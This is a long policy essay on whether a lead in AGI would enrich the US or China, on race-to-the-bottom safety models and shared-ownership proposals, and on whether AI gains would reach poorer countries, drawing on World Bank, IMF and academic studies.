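Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research and then make about ten years of progress in a year or less. A country that began a year before its rival could be far ahead by the time the rival started. He compares its military advantage to that of the American-led coalition in 1991, which beat Iraq's large army in six weeks with few losses. He adds that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to make AI safe.

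The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from an American think tank, says that the right programs could "secure dominance for the next century". It calls for several "moonshots" modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its main evidence is America's leading role in machinery, electricity and computing. It does not explain why a lead in AGI would last for a hundred years.

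The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instead predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and ...". An ecosystem includes customers, so this is an argument for selling American chips and models widely as well as for inventing the best ones.

China's official documents also emphasize the use of AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Neither document gives a date for AGI, although the Special Competitive Studies Project lists two research institutes in Beijing that openly pursue it.

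For a technical lead to make a country's people richer, five things have to happen:

1. The lead lasts long enough to matter.
2. Rivals cannot copy, steal or buy the technology.
3. The country's firms and public services put it to use.
4. The income goes to the country's residents rather than to foreigners.
5. Ordinary households get a share of that income.

Taxes, transfers and ownership largely decide whether households share the income, and a lead does nothing to guarantee it.

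### How long leads last

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949 with help from spies. The United States led by four years in a technology whose details it kept secret.

Leads in AI models have been shorter. The Special Competitive Studies Project cites reports that DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. Followers save money because they already know which methods work. They can also hire the leader's staff, train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or try to steal those models.

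Chips are harder to copy because they require machines that very few companies can build. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy is the second-tier H200. In November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries. Bessent was defending his government's policy, so he may have overstated China's lag. But if AGI needs enormous amounts of compute, a lead in chips could prolong a lead in models.

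China has an advantage in energy. It generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, twice the 4,439 generated in the United States. Cheap, plentiful power would let China run a larger number of less efficient chips, though it would still have to make or buy them.

The strongest reason to expect a lead to grow is that automated AI research can widen the gap in ability even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. At the pace Aschenbrenner projects, a one-year lead would be worth about ten years of progress at today's rate. How much the leader gained would depend largely on whether it could use that year to do something its rival could not later undo. If research soon ran into limits, such as slow experiments or a shortage of chips, the follower would close the gap.

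Military force is the most obvious way to make a temporary lead permanent. Iraq's defeat in 1991 is a poor guide to a conflict with China, though, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To coerce a nuclear power safely, the leading country would need AI that could find its rival's submarines, disable its missiles or intercept nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether AI could do this within a year.

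A rival that feared such a lead might also attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to giving a competitor dominance. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" foreign AGI systems used against the United States. China has the same reason to prepare such options against American data centers. A large lead could therefore make a country less secure while it lasted.

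### Whether adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a major technology through their economies than from inventing it. He disputes an older theory, which George Modelski and William Thompson helped develop, that a country rises by dominating new industries and earning the early profits.

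Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the late 1800s Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American firms used machine tools to make everything from sewing machines to bicycles, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the richer country. But American firms adopted computers more widely, helped by universities that had expanded computer science early.

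Faster adoption can outweigh a head start. In a simple example, country A gets a powerful AI system a year before country B, but A's firms hand over another 5 percent of their work to it each year, while B's firms hand over another 10 percent. B catches up two years after A's start. Five years after A's start, AI does 25 percent of the work in A and 40 percent in B.

These are only three cases, and other causes could explain them. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry finds that the United States and Germany overtook Britain's overall productivity largely by moving workers out of farming and improving services, rather than through gains in manufacturing relative to Britain. This counts against an explanation based on machine tools, though better services may also have come from adopting new methods. America also had a huge domestic market and cheap minerals. Japan's stagnation after 1990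 followed a crash in share and land prices that had little to do with computers.

Observers also disagree about which country is better at adoption today. Ding finds that China ranks much higher at inventing technology than at spreading it. The Special Competitive Studies Project thinks China is better organized for adoption, citing its national programs and millions of 5G base stations. Ding's measures seem more relevant because they include how widely firms use technologies such as cloud computing, whereas a fast mobile network does not show that a furniture factory uses AI well.

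AGI could weaken Ding's argument by supplying the engineers. A country that lacked people to install AI in its factories could have AI agents redesign the factories instead. But someone would still have to build the robots and power stations and approve the projects. A country good at construction might then gain more from AGI than the country that invented it, and China's record on electricity suggests it could build quickly.

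Much of the value would also go to users abroad. Suppose an American company charges a German factory $20 for an AI service that saves it $100. The factory gains $80. Even if the whole $20 is profit, American shareholders get only $12 of it if foreigners own 40 percent of the company, which was their share of American corporate stock in 2019. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create suggests this split would be normal. A country can therefore prosper without leading if it can buy the technology. But governments have good reason to worry about depending on a foreign supplier, since an American president could cut off the German factory as easily as a Chinese data center.

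### How rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models how competition between AI teams affects safety. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

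A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the next team by *Δ*. The follower can win by reducing its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. To remove the temptation, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than

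*s* = *Δ* / *e*,

with a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity is 0.5, safety doubles and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

If teams do not know anyone's capability, even their own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

again with a maximum of 1. With *μ* set to 1, so that the range of skill is as wide as the range of safety, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

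| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 42 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent |

Adding teams raises the risk in these cases because each team becomes less likely to win. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so each team has less to lose by being careless. Better information raises the risk because a follower then knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Without that knowledge, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning.

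Skill, by contrast, lowers the chance of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, raising *μ* from 1 to 4 cuts that chance from 67 to 23 percent, because the leader is usually far enough ahead to be careful.

This partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead allows more safety. But in the model, chance determines the lead and teams cannot invest to widen it. The model therefore cannot show whether a country that tries to pull ahead ends up safer or only provokes its rival to spend more.

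The model simplifies in other important ways. It assumes that teams choose their safety level once, at the same time, and know exactly how dangerous their choice is, whereas real companies can change course after an accident. It assumes that safety always slows teams down, although a company whose AI agents reliably follow instructions may sell more of them. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, but in a market the second-best product still sells.

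The model leaves out agreements between teams, which is its most important omission for policy. Two governments that agreed to slow down would need to check on each other, and that requires some of the information that is dangerous in the model. The safer conclusion is that sharing information about capabilities is risky without limits on how each side may respond, not that countries should hide their progress.

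### Five ways to organize development

Enmity in the model depends on what the losers expect to receive. Different ways of organizing AGI development would give rivals different shares of the proceeds and different amounts of control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares several of them:

| Arrangement | Who owns the proceeds | Who controls the system | What could make rivals accept it |
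|---|---|---|---|
| Private competition | Shareholders, after tax | Company boards, under the host country's laws | They can buy the products and perhaps some shares |
| National project | The state that runs it | That state's government, perhaps through its security services | Very little, unless it offers a treaty or a share |
| Shared laboratory, like the physics center CERN | Member states, on terms they negotiate | The member states jointly | Access to the results and a say in decisions |
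| Consortium, like the satellite network Intelsat | Member states, in line with their investment | Members, with votes based mainly on investment and use | A financial return and influence that can grow |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders around the world, after tax | Company boards and the host government, with votes for some foreign shareholders | Shares, votes and protection against seizure |

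A national project would give one government the most control. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project suggests placing an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general. The government could in principle share the proceeds equally among citizens, but secrecy would make it hard for them to insist on this. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

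A shared laboratory would be fairer to other countries but slower to create. It would need large public budgets and would have to protect dangerous models from theft while employing staff from many countries. CERN does not have this security problem because its physics has no comparable military use. A laboratory limited to American allies would be easier to protect, but it would leave out China, the rival whose acceptance matters most.

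Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium based in Washington, built a global satellite network and paid its members a return. It also had a second board in which each country had one vote, and the United States gradually gave up its early dominance. This model is attractive for AGI because countries that invest gain both money and influence. But the Soviet Union and its socialist allies built a competing network, Intersputnik. Any of the five arrangements could also face a rival, since none by itself stops a country from starting its own project.

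#### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom proposes that private companies build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including rival powers. Any one country might be limited to owning 20 percent of a company. Shares could carry one, 10 or 1,000 votes, with those carrying more than one reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would still regulate safety and could block a product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, force out foreign shareholders or impose special punitive taxes.

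Such shares could reduce the incentive to race. Suppose two rivals with an enmity of 1 each give the other 20 percent of their future proceeds. A safe victory is then worth 0.8 and a safe defeat 0.2, so losing is worth a quarter as much as winning, and enmity falls to 0.75. In the no-information version of the race model, this lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 33 percent. The approach works only if the rivals want money. Shares would do little to reassure a government that feared military defeat, and Bostrom accepts that they would not be enough to persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects.

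A foreign investor would also have to trust the host's promises, which a later Congress could break. Bostrom suggests placing data centers in several countries to make seizure difficult. An extreme option would be to give a group of foreign governments cryptographic keys that let enough of them, acting together, shut down the company's data centers. That would make the promises more believable, but a government that already stops Chinese firms from renting its chips would almost certainly refuse.

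The plan is fairer globally than a national project. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a national project would exclude almost everyone. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with Bostrom's estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and under the plan, people too poor to buy shares would depend on their governments or charities to buy some for them.

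A typical American, however, would do better under the national project with equal stakes. Poorer Americans own almost no shares, so under Bostrom's plan they would gain little unless the government taxed the profits. The plan would still allow ordinary profit taxes, but it calls for governments to rule out seizures such as Senator Sanders's proposal to take half of certain AI companies. A policy that shares the gains more widely at home could therefore make foreign investors trust the arrangement less.

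Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. One company could pause at a dangerous point without losing the race to a domestic competitor, but it could also charge monopoly prices. Several companies would keep prices down but have less room for caution. The current system resembles the version with several companies, and Anthropic's stock market listing moved it a little closer to open ownership, though not to shared control.

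### What the United States and China have agreed

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade consultations a few days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then published nearly identical commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs mainly in calling the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

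Neither government defined what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the countries were setting up (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important because they could keep problems from escalating (Wu, Associated Press, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

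Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day Bessent announced what he called an important agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention this agreement.

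| Subject | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments' written statements in September | Its agenda beyond "risks and benefits" |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements in September | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account in November | What counts as a major military action, and how either side could check |
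| Limits on developing AGI | None | Everything |
| Sharing ownership or proceeds | None | Everything |

The military understanding would be valuable if both armies followed it, but Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. An incident channel could also prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese power stations by mistake, a quick call might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war.

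These measures barely change the incentive to race. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. An agreement to slow down would need definitions, inspections and penalties, and a dialogue is at most a place to start negotiating them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

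## Whether the gains would reach poorer countries

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, and even a good agreement between them would not by itself make people in Malawi or Bangladesh richer. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) considers what AI could mean for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, a group that still includes China. AGI could provide medical care, teaching and engineering that these countries cannot afford today. It could also destroy demand for cheap labor, which helped South Korea and Taiwan grow rich.

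### Expertise without decades of training

A country needs many years to train a doctor, but a medical AI can serve another million patients as soon as it has enough compute. The World Bank therefore thinks AI could help poorer countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The benefit could be largest where experts are scarcest, because an AI's advice may be the only advice available to someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor, but only a small improvement for a patient in Boston who already has a specialist.

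Governments are short of experts too. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog. In Brazil, checking whether a case could go to the Supreme Court took 40 minutes before software that reads scanned court documents cut the time to five seconds.

Good software can still fail for mundane reasons. In Thai clinics, Google tested a tool that detects an eye complication of diabetes. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because of poor lighting. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours. A smarter model might cope with dark photographs, but the clinics would still need a reliable connection.

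In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have electricity and only about a quarter have internet access. Many state-owned utilities have to sell power to rural households below the market price, so they lose money on every extra unit and ration the supply. AGI might make power stations cheaper to build, but villages would still need someone to pay for the electricity.

### What trials have found so far

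A few field trials have tested AI tools in poorer countries:

| Use of AI | Size of the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Math tutoring by text message, Ghana | About 1,000 pupils in 11 schools | Nearly a year of extra learning in eight months, for about $5 per pupil |
| Monsoon forecasts for farmers, India | 250 villages | Some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms; others saved up to $560 |
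| Health advice for mothers, Kenya | 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Business advice by WhatsApp, Kenya | 640 entrepreneurs | No average gain; stronger businesses did better and weaker ones did worse |
| Advice for clinicians, Kenya | 39,849 visits to 15 clinics | Fewer errors, but no clear difference in how many patients felt better |

The Ghanaian result is impressive for the price, but it comes from only 11 schools, so a few unusually good ones could have distorted it. The forecasts helped because farmers could match their spending to the coming season. A farmer who expects late rains can spend less on seed.

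In the business trial, the weaker entrepreneurs tended to follow generic advice even when it did not suit them, while the stronger ones asked for more specific advice and used it better. A more capable AI might ask about the business before answering, which could help the weaker entrepreneurs most. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers found about 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the tool. Most patients recover from common illnesses anyway, so even a large trial can miss a real benefit. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run that study.

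Other tools have done badly. In Nigeria, one recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in rich countries. In Bangladesh, an algorithm that used mobile phone records was worse than ordinary methods at finding the poorest households. Such mistakes can easily go unnoticed. World Bank researchers reviewed 9,762 studies of AI in health and found only 17 that measured its causal effect on health, quality of care or efficiency in places with few resources.

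### Why cheap labor could lose its value

Poorer countries mostly rely on cheap labor and natural resources to compete in world trade. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue that AI could reduce the demand for both. The prices of these countries' exports would then fall relative to those of their imports, and whole nations could become poorer.

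AI could make countries that export oil, copper and other resources poorer by letting factories use resources more efficiently. If these countries' share of world output fell from 20 to 10 percent, their income would fall by a quarter even if world output grew by half. So far, however, the AI boom has created demand for poorer countries' exports. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, supply at least a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods, and some also mine the minerals that chips require.

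Automation in rich countries could limit wage growth in poorer countries before it eliminates jobs there. A garment worker in a poor country might earn $1 an hour while a worker in a rich country earns $25. With that gap, wages in the poor country can rise for decades, as South Korea's did, before its factories lose their advantage. If a robot in the rich country can do the same job for $3 an hour, the garment worker may stay employed, but wages can't rise much above $3. If the robot's cost then falls below $1, the worker loses the job or takes a pay cut.

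Office work is at risk sooner because AI can do it without robots. According to the World Bank, one large freelance platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. In South Asia, generative AI has reduced monthly job advertisements by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. But the evidence on outsourcing is mixed. Some studies find that AI increases it by making workers abroad more productive, and others find no effect.

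The profits from AI may also go abroad. Growiec and colleagues allow for this in their model and note that, for a country's residents, losing income to foreign owners is no different from losing it to autonomous AI systems. Suppose a country produces 100, all of it going to residents. AI raises output to 150, but foreign owners of models and machines receive 60. GDP has risen by half, while residents' income has fallen to 90. A 25 percent tax on the foreign owners' income would raise residents' income to 105, provided the owners did not leave.

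No institution can tax the countries that gain from AGI to compensate those that lose, and Korinek and Stiglitz point out that governments care mostly about their own citizens.

### Capital that flows to richer countries

AI could also hurt countries that barely use it, by drawing investment away from them. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models the world as 17 regions. Each year, companies in each region choose between an older technology and a new one that needs more capital and less labor. The new one pays off where wages are high and capital is cheap, so rich countries adopt it first.

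In the main scenario, the American labor share falls ten times as fast as it would under business as usual, and capital's share of income rises from about 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060. By 2050, American GDP is more than 70 percent above its normal path, but world GDP is barely different from its own, because savings are scarce. An Ethiopian textile mill that returns 8 percent a year can attract investors who would otherwise earn 4 percent, but not if they could earn 12 percent from American robots. People also save less now if they expect to be richer later, and this worsens the shortage. World output grows strongly only in the second half of the century.

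This is a useful warning that high returns in one country can slow growth in others. But in the model, China cannot adopt the most advanced technology until 2046, whereas it already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. In the model, AI also requires heavy investment wherever people use it, but an AI tutor that costs $5 per pupil does not. If robots could build more robots, as full AGI would allow, the shortage of capital might end much sooner.

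Using a later version of the model, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) find in *The Global Transition* that transformative AI raises America's share of world output in 2100 from 14.4 to 25.3 percent and China's from 14.9 to 16.9 percent. The rest of the world's share therefore falls from about 71 to 58 percent. These countries could still be richer than without AI, but only if AI raised world output by at least 22 percent.

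### How large the gap might become

Forecasts based on AI as a tool are less dramatic. The World Bank reports these estimates of average yearly growth during the 2020s:

| | Without AI | With AI, most optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.1 percent | 4.9 percent |

With AI, both advanced and poorer economies grow faster, but the poorer ones catch up more slowly than they would without it. Without AI, their total output would double relative to that of advanced economies in about 25 years. With AI, it would take about 56 years. In the least optimistic case, AI adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in advanced economies, so it would hardly change the gap.

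*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also finds that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. It compares countries by how much of their work AI could affect, how well prepared they are, and how easily they can get data and technology. Better preparation would probably not close the whole gap. For the world as a whole, the IMF estimates that AI could add about 0.5 percentage points to growth each year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost says IMF* (2025). The World Trade Organization expects AI to raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025).

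Poorer countries may gain less from AI partly because of the work their people do. A bank has more use for a language model than a rice farm does. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), which covers 56 economies and 16 industries, finds that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labor gain the most in the short run. *AI and the global productivity divide*, by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, gives the same explanation for why the poorest countries may benefit less.

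Because poorer countries have fewer office jobs, they also have fewer jobs at risk. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The gap is much smaller for jobs in which it could make workers more productive, at 16.2 and 18.7 percent respectively. If these estimates are right, poorer countries could get nearly as much help from AI as richer ones, with much less disruption.

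However, this advantage lasts only while AI is bad at physical work. In one of the World Bank's scenarios, AI learns to do manual tasks, and by 2035 it can affect more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, including many in farming and factories. The World Bank deliberately does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive, so its main estimates are of little use for understanding an economy that does not need workers.

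A poorer country's gains from AI may depend more on how quickly its people adopt it than on what kind of work they do. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Slower adoption explains about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains. The World Bank sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries, though governments can influence adoption more easily than they can change what their economies produce.

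### What poorer countries could do themselves

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that exporting cheap manufactured goods will remain a path out of poverty. They suggest several smaller efforts instead, such as using AI to improve farming and services, and spending public money on schools and roads, which employ many people and are useful in themselves. Rich countries largely decide which technologies companies invent, but poorer ones can adapt those technologies to use more labor.

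Farming may be the most durable of these options for families that own their land, because they would keep any extra harvest even if nobody would hire them. Schools and road building would provide jobs only until machines could do the work more cheaply, and governments would need tax revenue to pay for them.

Some governments also want their own AI industries, but building the most advanced models is unrealistic for nearly all of them. The largest cloud companies are investing $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP. David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that governments already deep in debt have little money for AI programs and often measure the full cost poorly. He would rather they improved governance and made it easier for businesses to use AI.

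Data centers are also a poor store of wealth. Processors bought for $1 billion would be worth about $170 million after five years if they lost 30 percent of their value each year. A country that owns a data center still depends on foreign companies for the chips and may face higher electricity prices.

The best argument for national AI programs is that a country could lose access to foreign AI. The World Bank suggests a cheaper way to protect against this, in which neighboring countries share data centers and run open-weight models on them. Developers can also adapt these models to local languages. Southeast Asia's SEA-LION models sometimes outperform the largest global models in the region's languages.

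If AGI made people's labor worthless, access to AI or a shared data center would not give them an income. Their country would need to own something that AGI made more valuable. It could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Bostrom's Open Global Investment plan envisages, without running anything itself. But borrowing to buy them would be a large gamble for a government that pays 10 percent interest on its debt.

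### Ways to share across borders

Richer countries and AI companies could share the gains in several ways:

| Method | Who would pay | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices in poor countries | AI companies or their richer customers | Courts, if a contract or law requires it |
| Open-weight models | The developers | Nobody needs to once people have copies |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders of extremely profitable companies | Courts, if the promise is legally binding |
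| Taxes on multinational companies | Mainly shareholders, perhaps also customers | Each government within its borders |
| Aid or a global fund | Taxpayers in rich countries | Only the donors' own parliaments and voters |

#### Cheap or free access

Schnidman and Korinek conclude in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies* that an AI company can do more good by charging low prices than by making enormous profits and giving them away. It can also charge less in poor countries. If a medical consultation costs 10 cents of compute and sells for $1 in the United States, the company could sell it for 10 cents in Malawi without losing money. It would have to stop American firms from buying at the Malawian price, which would be easier for a service limited to registered clinics than for a general chatbot.

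Users of open-weight models do not have to rely on the developer to keep prices low, because nobody can take back a copy they have downloaded. But they still need computers to run it. Companies have less reason to publish a model that cost billions to train, and governments may forbid them to publish one that could help someone design a virus. The share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank.

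HIV drugs are an encouraging precedent. In 2000, they cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. Indian companies began to sell copies for a few hundred dollars, and within about a decade the price was close to $100. International donors then paid for millions of people's treatment. Cheap copies let the same aid treat many more people, and open-weight models could likewise let aid provide AI tutoring or diagnosis to many more people.

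#### A promise to share extreme profits

In 2020 the researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of world output. A company that signs early gives up little, because such profits seem unlikely.

If the clause took 20 percent of profits above roughly $1.2 trillion, or 1 percent of world output, Nvidia would owe nothing, since it earns about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. A company that earned $2.2 trillion would owe $200 billion, about as much as all official aid in 2024. Divided among 6.8 billion people, that would be $29 each. The money could pay for a lot of health care or schooling but would not replace anyone's wages.

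Companies could also avoid the threshold by splitting up, or by spending their profits on more data centers. And they may drop the promise before it costs them anything. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025 to make it easier to raise money, and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit could still become very rich, but its directors decide how much to spend abroad.

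#### International taxes

Korinek and Stiglitz favor international rules that let countries tax digital transactions within their borders. Countries that act alone have less power. In Benzell and Ye's model, a country that raises its corporate tax by itself loses so much investment that everyone there is worse off.

Even a good tax agreement might bring the poorest countries little money. Suppose AI companies owe $100 billion in tax, and governments divide it according to where the companies make their sales. Countries with 9 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of the sales would get $1 billion. If governments divided it by population, these countries would get $9 billion, but rich countries would have to give up revenue.

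The global minimum tax shows that countries can agree on a tax and how far a powerful country can weaken that agreement. In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, and many have since put it into law. After pressure from the United States, governments agreed in January 2026 to exempt companies based there from the tax's main international rules. Countries can still apply a minimum tax to the profits those companies report locally. A companion plan to let countries tax some of the profits large companies make from local customers never took effect.

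Since most leading AI companies are American, the exemption covers many of the profits that poorer countries would most like to tax. Those countries also have little say in the rules on AI. The UN's trade and development agency found in 2025 that 118 countries, most of them poorer ones, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance.

#### Vaccines and aid

Rich countries are least likely to share when supplies are short. COVAX, the international program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half that number. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India halted exports when its own cases surged. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If AGI needed scarce compute, governments might similarly put their own hospitals and companies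 first. A fund that had already paid for capacity in several countries would be safer than one that had to buy it during a shortage.

Ordinary aid does not depend on a shortage ending, but donors can cut it whenever they like. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. In 2024, donor governments gave about 0.33 percent of their national income, less than half of the UN's 1970 target of 0.7 percent, and only four countries met it.

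Relieving extreme poverty would cost little compared with world output. An extra dollar a day for the roughly 800 million people who live in it would cost about $290 billion a year, or a quarter of 1 percent of world output. If AGI doubled output, that share would fall by half. But donor countries now give a smaller share of their income in aid than the roughly 0.5 percent they gave in 1960, even though they are several times richer.
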